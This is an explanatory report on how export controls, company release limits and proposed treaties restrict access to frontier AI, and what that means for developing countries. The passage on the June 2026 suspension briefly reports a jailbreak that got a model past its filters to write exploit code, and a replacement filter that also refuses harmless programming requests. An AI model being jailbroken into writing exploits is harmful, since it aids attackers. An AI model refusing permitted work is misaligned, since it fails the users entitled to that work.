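# Restrictions on Access to Frontier AI and the Dispute over Developing Countries' Right to Development

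## Who controls advanced computing and AI models

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them, using chips that only a few firms can make. Some governments and some of these companies already limit what people in other countries may buy or use, and researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI training everywhere. Critics in developing countries object that such limits would hold back their economies, citing the right to development, which the United Nations General Assembly proclaimed in 1986. The strength of this objection depends partly on who controls the technology now and how they could withhold it.

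### How developers make a model

A modern AI model starts as a very large set of numbers with more or less random values. During training, developers repeatedly run text, code and images through the model, measure how far its output is from what they wanted, and adjust the numbers slightly. The final numbers are called the model weights, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Running a model, or inference, means using the fixed weights to compute an answer to a question.

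Both activities use compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Training runs are measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and a large run might take 10^26 of them. Analysts state a country's or a company's chip holdings in H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, which performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed, a plausible rate in practice, one H100 would need some 8,000 years for the large run, and 30,000 of them would need a little over three months. American export rules use a related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length of the numbers in bits. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (990 times 16).

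After training a model, a developer can keep the weights and sell the model's answers, or publish the weights as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. A panel of 40 scientists that the General Assembly set up in 2025 compared these choices in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Open weights let outsiders adapt a model to local needs and keep sensitive data at home, and the developer cannot take the model back. That also leaves the developer with almost no way to stop misuse. Developers that keep the weights have the most control over misuse, though the panel judged even that control insufficient.

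### Four points at which access can end

A government or firm that wants to use advanced AI can buy chips, rent them, obtain a model's weights, or pay to use a model through its owner's service. In each case, someone else can refuse access.

Buying chips gives the most independence, because the owner can train new models as well as run existing ones. Chip sales are also where a government can most easily inspect what crosses its border. But once the chips arrive, the seller can hardly recall them.

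Rented chips stay in a cloud company's data centre, and the customer sends work to them over the internet. Nothing physical crosses a border, so a rule about shipping chips does not by itself stop the rental. But the customer depends on a provider that can close the account. Three American firms (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) hold roughly 65% of the world market, according to The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders*.

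Model weights can be copied as a file. A developer may refuse to publish them, or a state may forbid their export, but a copy already downloaded keeps working. According to the South African Institute of International Affairs paper *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, this is why Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The institute cautions that the downloaded model still runs on someone else's chips. A country that has the weights but no hardware must still rely on cloud companies.

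Most users never handle a model's weights. They send requests to the owner's service, often through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call on another. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, counted 95 notable models released in 2025. Developers offered 45 of them through an API, more than through any other channel. API access costs a newcomer the least and is the easiest kind of access to withdraw. The Cairo Review calls it the most effective chokepoint, because a provider can simply stop answering requests, while smugglers can move chips through loopholes.

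### Where the chips, money and models are

A single company holds at least 80% of the world market at each of three steps in the AI chip supply chain, the United Nations panel reported. ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs most of the chips used for AI. World AI computing capacity grew 3.3-fold a year from 2022 and reached the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, according to Stanford HAI.

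According to the United Nations panel, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. Owners can keep clusters secret, but no plausible number of hidden clusters would shift much of the total to Africa or Latin America. The panel also counted 59 notable models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from the rest of the world. Stanford HAI counted 50 American and 30 Chinese models. The difference may be due to its use of a February 2026 snapshot of a database that the research group Epoch AI keeps extending. In both counts, private firms produced about nine in ten of the models.

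Private investment in AI companies is more concentrated still. Of the $344.7 billion that investors put in worldwide in 2025, about 83% went to the United States, on Stanford HAI's figures. The table sets that investment beside the number of data centres in six countries:

| Country | Data centres, 2025 | Private AI investment, 2025 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5,427 | 285.9 |
| Germany | 529 | 3.9 |
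| United Kingdom | 523 | 5.9 |
| China | 449 | 12.4 |
| Brazil | 197 | outside the top 15 |
| India | 153 | 4.1 |

Neither column is a good measure of AI power on its own. The data-centre figures count buildings of every size, including many with no AI chips, which is why Germany ranks ahead of China. The investment figures exclude state money. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that Chinese government funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, so the real gap between the United States and China is smaller than 23 to 1. Although China has 15% of compute, Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026.

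Even wealthy countries can lack large AI computing clusters. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American research institute, found no major publicly known AI chip cluster in operation in Australia, Italy or South Korea. All the big reported AI data centres in Europe together appear to hold less computing power than one site in Indiana that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic. Part of the explanation is that the industry's cost structure favours companies that are already large. The Cairo Review reports that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about $40 million for the training run alone and over $100 million with staff and research, while serving one more customer afterwards costs almost nothing.

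### Compute North, Compute South and the desert

Totals by country do not show what is available near a developer in Lima or Nairobi. To find out, Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), went through the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, in October 2023. They listed every "cloud region" (a cluster of linked data centres near a named city) and the types of Nvidia chip that customers could rent there.

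They found cloud regions in 39 countries and territories, 30 of which had AI chips. They use "Compute North" for countries that host chips suited to training models, and "Compute South" for those whose chips are more useful for running models that others have trained. Most of the world is "Compute Desert", with no public cloud AI compute. The H100, then the newest chip, was available only in eight US regions and one Dutch region. South Africa was the only African country with AI chips in a public cloud region, and its one such region offered the V100, a chip from 2017.

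The labels do not match the usual division between rich and poor countries. Switzerland had nothing newer than the V100 either, while India had the A100, the H100's immediate predecessor. The census left out private clusters and Google's own chips, and it could not establish how many chips each region had. Cloud companies keep that number secret, and the experts interviewed for the census thought it would show an even larger American lead. A further count from the Oxford Internet Institute, quoted by Deloitte, found that 34 countries host public AI compute and 24 have compute suitable for training, which leaves around 160 United Nations members with no public AI compute.

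The distinction matters to the dispute because a Compute South country can use AI locally but has to go abroad to develop it. Even when AI is hosted locally, control may lie abroad if a foreign company owns the data centre or supplies the chips.

### What a chip costs in Nairobi

Africa has about 1% of the world's data-centre capacity, according to SAIIA. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, counts roughly 260 data centres on the continent, under 6% of the number in the United States.

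Price is the other obstacle. Widely repeated figures put the cost of a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that most AI runs on, at 75% of annual economic output per person in Kenya, 69% in Senegal and 22% in South Africa. Brookings, an American think tank, gives all three figures and says that they refer to Nvidia's A100. That can hardly be right, because Kenya's output per person is around $2,000, so 75% is about $1,500, and an A100 costs several times as much. *Bridging the new digital divide*, an article from the GSMA, the phone industry's association, gives the Kenyan and Senegalese figures for an unspecified GPU, which fits the arithmetic better. It also reports that Nvidia's most powerful chips sell for up to $40,000, or about twenty years of Kenyan output per person. The percentages therefore understate the problem for anyone who wants to train a large model.

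Renting computing power avoids the cost of buying hardware, but lower incomes still make it harder to afford. *AI in Africa* (2024), a study for the development programme AI4D, found that compute cost about the same in Africa as elsewhere and was expensive only relative to incomes. In May 2026, however, an hour on an H100 chip cost $13.55 in Africa, compared with a world average of $7.32. These figures come from a single price-tracking company, quoted by allAfrica. The company's chief executive attributes the higher price to scarce supply and expensive electricity.

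*Only five percent of Africa's AI talent has the compute power* (Tsado and Lee, 2024) uses a survey of usage to show the effect on working developers. Among 11,000 data scientists on Zindi, an African network that Lee co-founded, 1% had GPUs at their workplace and 4% paid for them in the cloud. Most of those paying could spend no more than about $1,000 a month. The other 95% used ordinary laptops or a free Google service. Tsado and Lee were campaigning for donors to fund African compute, so their conclusions should be treated with some care, but the figures come from the network's own records. These obstacles would all exist without export rules, so any estimate of the harm done by restrictions has to separate it from the harm done by poverty and a shortage of electricity.

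### Who counts as a developing country

The United Nations has no binding definition of a developing country, and World Trade Organization members largely decide for themselves whether they are one. In negotiations, the term usually means the states that bargain together as the Group of 77 (G77). Seventy-seven countries founded the group in 1964, at the first UN conference on trade and development, and it now has more than 130 members. It speaks as "the Group of 77 and China" because China supports its positions but does not regard itself as an ordinary member.

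This makes for an odd coalition on AI, one that includes Chad and Haiti but also Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich enough to buy thousands of chips if the seller's government permits it. China is a target of American restrictions and also one of the two countries that everyone else depends on. Cai and Guan divide the "Global South" into four types by capability and priorities. At one end, India, Brazil and the Gulf states seek technological autonomy, and at the other, small island states rely on outside frameworks. They doubt that the Global South will act as a bloc on AI, and expect loose cooperation on particular matters such as the price of compute. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, that take no part in the major talks on AI governance.

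### Three kinds of restriction

People often mean different things by "restricting AI". One kind of restriction is an export control, a national law that requires permission to send goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The United States applies such controls to advanced chips. The government that writes the law decides whom to trust, and its own companies can still use the technology at home.

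A company can also limit a release when no law requires it. It may withhold the weights, decline to serve some countries, or hold a model back from nearly everyone, including people in its own country. The United Nations panel noted that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed risk thresholds they set themselves, with no standard test or outside check. The Cairo Review observes that firms tend to go further than export rules require, so a customer who loses access may not know whether a government or a company made the decision.

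No international cap on AI training or chip holdings exists. Researchers have drafted proposals for states to agree to one, but no treaty is in force, and no international body has the power to impose a limit. The UN's scientific panel cannot do so because its role is "scientific rather than regulatory" (UN News, 2026).

A developing country's objection depends on the type of restriction. It can object to an export control on the grounds that another state has shut it out while advancing rapidly itself. It can make a similar objection to a company's restrictions, though it has no vote over the company and usually no treaty to invoke. If a cap also bound the United States and China, the objection would be that equal limits could make the present distribution of compute permanent, since some countries start with 75% of it and others with none.

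## National rules that already limit access abroad

The broadest American export control on AI mostly went unenforced. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office. Earlier BIS rules had covered advanced chips bound for China and a few dozen other countries. The new rule required a licence to send these chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions.

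### The AI Diffusion Rule of 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave security as the main reason for its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It argued that advanced models could help non-experts build weapons of mass destruction, and could support cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also expected the same models to improve health care and education, provided that vetted organisations ran them under secure conditions. Commercial advantage was also a reason. The White House fact sheet *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

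The rule put each country in one of three groups. Eighteen destinations could import chips with few obstacles: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. All of them are rich and none belongs to the G77. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other countries under a US arms embargo could get almost nothing. The remaining countries, about 120 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), each faced a cap. They included most developing countries, but also Switzerland, Israel and Poland.

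The cap was 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027 combined, or about 50,000 H100s at roughly 15,800 TPP each. A buyer could also import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without counting towards the country's cap. Vetted data-centre operators could apply for a separate authorisation.

Few developing countries would have come near the cap. Nvidia's most powerful chips cost up to $40,000 each, so 50,000 of them would cost up to $2 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. Running at 40% of their top speed, 50,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. The limit therefore made little practical difference to Senegal. It mattered to Brazil, India and the Gulf states, where companies or governments could plan larger sites, and it would have become more restrictive each year as the leading companies' clusters grew.

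The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. A developer that kept a model's weights private needed a licence to send them abroad if training had taken 10^26 operations or more. *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, from the law firm Akin, explains that open-weight models stayed outside the control. Use through an API was also outside it. An Indonesian bank could have kept sending questions to an American model, but the model's developer would have needed a licence to give the bank a copy to run in Jakarta.

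None of this happened, because on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it accused of stifling American innovation. The formal repeal took another 18 months, and in the meantime some exporters were unsure which older controls still applied. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS answered part of this question on 31 May 2026, confirming that a company from an arms-embargoed country still needs a licence for advanced chips, even if the subsidiary that buys them is elsewhere.

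### The November 2026 rule: chips sent to five countries

BIS released a replacement rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It addresses chip rental by Chinese companies, which could not import the best American chips but could rent them from data centres in third countries, some of them in Southeast Asia. The rule therefore restricts chip exports to certain destinations and, separately, certain users' access to data centres.

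Anyone who wants to ship advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a US licence. All five countries belong to the G77. US officials believe chips sold there are more likely than chips sold elsewhere to reach prohibited buyers. They judge each application separately and, according to the National Law Review (2026), consider US national security, the quality of the country's export controls and how well the country cooperates with US enforcement. The rule also abolished the 2025 exception for small orders, so a São Paulo university's order for a single server may need a licence unless one of the few remaining exceptions applies.

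An exporter does not need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. It only has to send BIS a monthly report on the parties, the chips and the quantities. If an American cloud company and an Indonesian one each build a data centre in Jakarta, the American company can install chips as fast as Nvidia delivers them, while the Indonesian company has to apply for a licence and wait for a decision from BIS, which may refuse.

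In both cases the chips would be in Indonesia, and Indonesian developers could rent them. But the exemption gives the foreign owner a more certain delivery date, which also makes its project easier to finance. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), an industry guide by the law firm Katten, already advises lenders to check borrowers for export-control risk. The likely result is more local computing power under foreign control. How strong this effect becomes depends on how many licences BIS grants, and there is no record yet because the rule is less than three weeks old.

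An older licence requirement still applies to a longer list of countries, and BIS can add countries to the group of five. The table summarises the rules for buying chips, drawing on Katten and on A&O Shearman's guide, *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Its examples for the older list come from Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), so some countries' status may have changed since.

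| Where the chips are going | Licence | How BIS judges applications |
|---|---|---|
| China, Macau and 23 other arms-embargoed countries | Required | Normally refuses, except for some weaker chips for China and Macau |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Required, unless the recipient is US-headquartered | Case by case |
| Older list, including Egypt, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam | Required | Normally approves |
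| United Arab Emirates | Required, unless all parties have prior approval | Normally approves |
| Most other countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria | Not required for ordinary purchases | Not applicable |

The new rule is looser for most developing countries than the 2025 rule would have been, because they need no licence and face no cap. But Brazil and the four Southeast Asian countries have lost the known allowance of 50,000 H100s that the 2025 rule would have given each of them. The new rule sets no ceiling for them but guarantees no minimum.

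Almost all countries that hope to design their own AI chips would rely on a foreign factory, such as TSMC's, to make them. Under the new rule, a factory needs a licence to deliver advanced AI chips to a designer that BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Only designers from a list of mostly allied countries and Taiwan can qualify as authorised, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight. Even Israel, a close ally with a large chip industry, is not on that list.

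### The November 2026 rule: who uses a data centre

The other half of the rule applies in every country. A supplier needs a licence to send chips to a data centre if it knows the centre gives, or will give, companies from the arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 760 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,800), which would cost roughly $30 million at the top price and take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the threshold is less than half the small-order limit in the 2025 rule.

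Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites, because BIS adds up the capacity of linked data centres. If a data centre in Johannesburg buys chips for local customers and later rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs its permission. Data centres that already had such customers in November have 90 days to obtain a licence. If a centre will not reveal enough about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, which makes the centre very hard to supply. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, but not data centres that American companies run.

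The arms-embargo list, which was not drawn up with AI in mind, includes some of the world's poorest countries. Eleven of its countries are on the United Nations list of least developed countries: Afghanistan, Burma, Cambodia, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Eritrea, Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan and Yemen. North Korea, Syria and Zimbabwe are also poor. The rest are Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Lebanon, Libya, Nicaragua, Russia and Venezuela, with Macau added separately.

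The limit on rentals hardly matters to companies in Haiti or South Sudan, few of which could pay for 760 H100s. The ban on purchases matters more, because it has no minimum threshold and BIS normally refuses applications. On paper, China gets slightly better terms than the other countries on the list, because since January 2026 BIS has considered applications for some weaker AI chips case by case, but only for China and Macau.

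The rule may also affect neighbouring countries. According to Holland & Knight, it covers a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a company from a listed country or supplies models to one. A Kenyan firm that rents 1,000 H100s and sells its models to banks in Zimbabwe and the Democratic Republic of the Congo could bring its data centre under the licence requirement, at least on a broad reading. The law firms' guides do not make clear how much of the Kenyan firm's computing power would count.

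The rule may not survive a challenge in court. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was a service and not covered by export law. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such rentals, but Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale says it is unclear whether BIS has the authority for every part of the rule.

### Project Glasswing and staged release

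Some limits on access come from the companies themselves. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model but did not release it to the public because it judged the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools. In a staged release like this, a small vetted group gets a model first, and others follow when the developer thinks its safeguards are good enough.

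The launch partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and Nvidia. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction sounded necessary to him, since the model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

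On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. For most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company did not publish a list of countries, but a press report in Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* names 14, of which India is the only developing country.

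People elsewhere still gain something from the programme. The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, and when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs one, computers in Nairobi become safer too. These repairs do not protect locally written software, such as a national tax portal or a regional bank's payment system. A criterion of 100 million affected people also disadvantages small countries, which may have only a tenth as many people.

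The public waited nine weeks for a version of the model, a short delay compared with most in technology transfer, but that version has filters that the partners' version lacks. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Anthropic still restricted the successor, Mythos 5.1, to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, so any head start for defenders is temporary.

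### The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's own restrictions did not satisfy the US government for long. On 9 June the company released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters that blocked most cybersecurity tasks, while Mythos 5 had fewer filters and went to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either of two of its AI models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter, and News Times carried its report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

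The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Willison (2026) ran a script that kept sending requests to Fable 5 that evening and logged the last successful connection just before 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived.

In the letter, Lutnick cited a law on emerging technologies and a regulation meant to keep goods from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia, but he did not explain the danger. Anthropic believed the real cause was a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's filters. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the company objected that such a narrow flaw was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that no developer could release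 a new model under that standard. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear rules.

Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June. The next day Bloomberg published the letter, and by then politicians in Britain, Canada, France and the Netherlands were calling for more control over the AI their countries use. Within a week, over 100 American and allied security experts asked the US government to lift the order, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded the powers Congress gave his department.

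The lawsuit concerns whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, as the government claims. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this position stretches the law considerably. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner legally counts as an export, even inside the United States, but a user of Fable 5 sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. The government's best reply may be that a rival can distill the model by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. If the government's reading stands, any American model that runs in the cloud could come under the same control.

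On Friday 26 June, Lutnick let organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the list had over 100 entries, all US companies and federal agencies. Everyone else still needed a licence, and Fable 5 remained unavailable. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, without being ordered to.

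Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, 18 days after he issued it, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on how it releases future models. Sobhan (2026) noted in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement. Glasswing partners outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5 when the order ended.

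Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published that day, attributes the suspension to a finding by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities when given the same tasks, and that every model it tested could write the code, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model outside the order's reach. If so, attackers could get the same help elsewhere despite the suspension. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, however, and the administration says the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's warning. Anthropic did add a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but the filter also refuses harmless programming requests more often.

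The order applied equally to friends and rivals. Germany and Japan, both exempt under the 2025 rule, lost access at the same time as Chad, and the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* described this as the arrival of a long-feared "kill switch". Yasmine Abdillahi of the Atlantic Council writes that African governments had no part in the dispute and read about it in the news, with no warning and no way to appeal. She also acknowledges that few institutions had come to depend on the two models. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, and Anthropic's older models kept working throughout, so the direct loss to any developing country was small. A similar order against a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would cause greater losses.

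### China's draft export controls

China, the main alternative supplier, is also preparing export controls. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, AI agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, for example in a data centre in Malaysia (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). The ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim of the proposal was to prevent misuse.

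The draft's wide exemptions include access through websites, apps and APIs, which is the kind of access that Washington cut off in June. The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or scientific papers, so Malaysia's national programme, which runs on a downloaded DeepSeek model, could continue as before. Future open-source exports of restricted technology would still need a licence, though under a simpler procedure, and the draft does not guarantee that Chinese companies will keep publishing the weights of their best models.

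Until the final list comes into force, companies must register in advance any exports of the technologies on the proposed list, according to ChinaTalk's October article *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

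## Proposed international caps on AI training and chips

An international cap, unlike an export control, would also bind the leading countries, because every state that accepted it would have to enforce the same limit on its own territory. Researchers have proposed several such caps, two of them in full treaty texts.

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that wants to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that if only the leading countries stopped, this would only change who builds it first. They estimate that if the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.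 If China stopped too, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years and could then continue. They therefore want the cap to cover Chile and Nigeria, although neither is close to building such a system.

This argument depends on the premise that a superintelligent system built anywhere could kill people everywhere. Scher and colleagues believe that it could, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify a halt. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Anyone who thinks the risk is much smaller has less reason to restrict countries that are far behind in AI.

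Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed earlier proposals and found two more practical reasons for international rules. The chip supply chain crosses many borders, so states need each other's help to check compliance, and competition between states can lead them to neglect safety. The review omits global inequality because the proposals do not directly address it.

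### Training, chips and research under the 2025 draft

The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission, and smaller runs would not. To get permission, the developer's government would report the run in advance to a new technical body and give the body's staff access to all the training code and data. Inspectors from the United States and China would then visit the data centre, and both would have to approve the run in writing before training could start. The technical body could pause the run later if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also exempt uses it considered safe, such as medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

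The 10^24 limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that was near the frontier in August 2025, took about three times that much computation to train, and the largest training runs take at least a hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues set it below the level at which they expect danger because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

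They count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed the limit by mid-2025. Those models would stay in use, because the draft restricts new training. American and Chinese companies could therefore keep selling access to models that no other country would be allowed to match. Open-weight models that people had already downloaded would reduce this advantage. But the draft caps further training of any older model at 10^23 FLOP, so nobody could turn a downloaded copy into a much stronger model.

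The draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be kept at a declared site, where inspectors could check what the chips were doing. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two servers with eight H100s each would be exempt, but adding a third in the same building would bring all 24 chips under the rule. Governments would have 120 days to find and register every such group. The American rule on rentals by companies from arms-embargoed countries starts at about 760 H100s, so the draft would cover far smaller users, including some university departments.

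The draft agreement sets no limit on the number of AI chips a country may own. Brazil, for example, could run existing models on 100,000 chips in a monitored data centre. However, the agreement's governing council could limit how many chips the world's factories make each year, allowing for replacements and "modest expansion". The draft has no rule for sharing out a limited supply, so countries that start with few chips might continue to have few.

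Scher and colleagues' draft would also restrict research, because better methods have cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds a year, which would soon make a fixed limit useless. The restrictions cover work on stronger or more efficient training methods for general-purpose models, on training across scattered sites, and on more efficient AI chips. States could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited part of this work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain legal. The restrictions would especially hurt countries with little compute, because more efficient training is one of the few ways they could catch up.

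### Votes, benefits and penalties

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. They would decide by consensus, so either could block any decision. They could admit other members, but the draft reserves no seat for a developing country.

Other states could speak in Council debates if the Council invited them. Each would send a representative to the division that classifies research. They could also request inspections, recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council would not have to adopt their recommendations. Its own amendments would bind every member state once the United States and China agreed, whereas under the default rule of treaty law an amendment binds only the states that accept it.

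The Council would also settle disputes. If an American inspector refused to approve an Indian training run, India could complain to the Council, where the United States has a veto. Kenya could ask for an inspection of an American data centre, but the United States would have to consent.

In return, member states would get easier access to chips. The technical body would normally approve chip sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. This looks better for the Democratic Republic of the Congo, whose applications the United States now normally refuses, although the draft does not oblige the US government to drop its own export controls. Machines for making chips would need the Council's unanimous approval, so a country without a chip factory could not build one unless the United States and China both agreed.

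No article provides other states with money, models or computing power. Members would need the owner's permission to access models they had not trained. Scher and colleagues mention access to AI infrastructure as a possible inducement. In an appendix, which they describe as a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, they suggest that countries might pool resources so that each could benefit without its own full programme. The Council's members would pay the agreement's regular budget, so poor countries would owe no dues, but every state would have to fund its own enforcement agency and the search for chips.

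The draft describes penalties in much more detail than benefits. A state that broke the limits, whether or not it had signed, could face trade sanctions, visa bans and asset restrictions, then sabotage of its computers and, as a last resort, military strikes on its data centres. Under the draft, anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence. If a government outside the agreement trained a model for its schools with 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the members could treat that as a threat to everyone's survival.

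Any use of force would have to be necessary and proportionate, and the draft forbids permanent occupation. The Council would review each case afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding against itself. A state could leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable every chip cluster above the 16-chip limit. Members could still use force against it if it later broke the training limits.

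### What a national language-model project could still do

Suppose a government wants a model that works well in its own languages. Assume that it trains on H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed. Each chip then performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which gives these training times:

| Chips | 10^22 FLOP (no permission needed up to here) | 10^23 FLOP (limit for further training of older models) | 10^24 FLOP (limit for new models) |
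|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 750 | 9 hours | 4 days | 39 days |

Scher and colleagues give shorter times for 16 chips: 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. They assume 50% utilization and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast. Under either set of assumptions, a small unmonitored cluster could easily reach 10^22 FLOP but would take years to reach 10^24.

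The cheapest option for the government is to adapt an open-weight model. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). 10^22 FLOP is therefore enough to train a model with 8 billion weights on about 200 billion tokens, probably far more text than most African languages have online. The project could do this training without asking anyone's permission, using about 7,000 chip-hours, or under three weeks on two servers. That would have cost $51,000 at the average world rental price in May 2026 and $95,000 at the African price.

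Training a model from scratch up to the cap would take about 700,000 chip-hours, which would cost $5 million at the world price or $9.5 million at the African price. That would be enough for the government to train a model of the same size on about 20 trillion tokens. Few poor countries would spend that much, so most would run out of money before they reached the cap. A richer country such as India or Saudi Arabia could afford far more but would have to stop at the cap.

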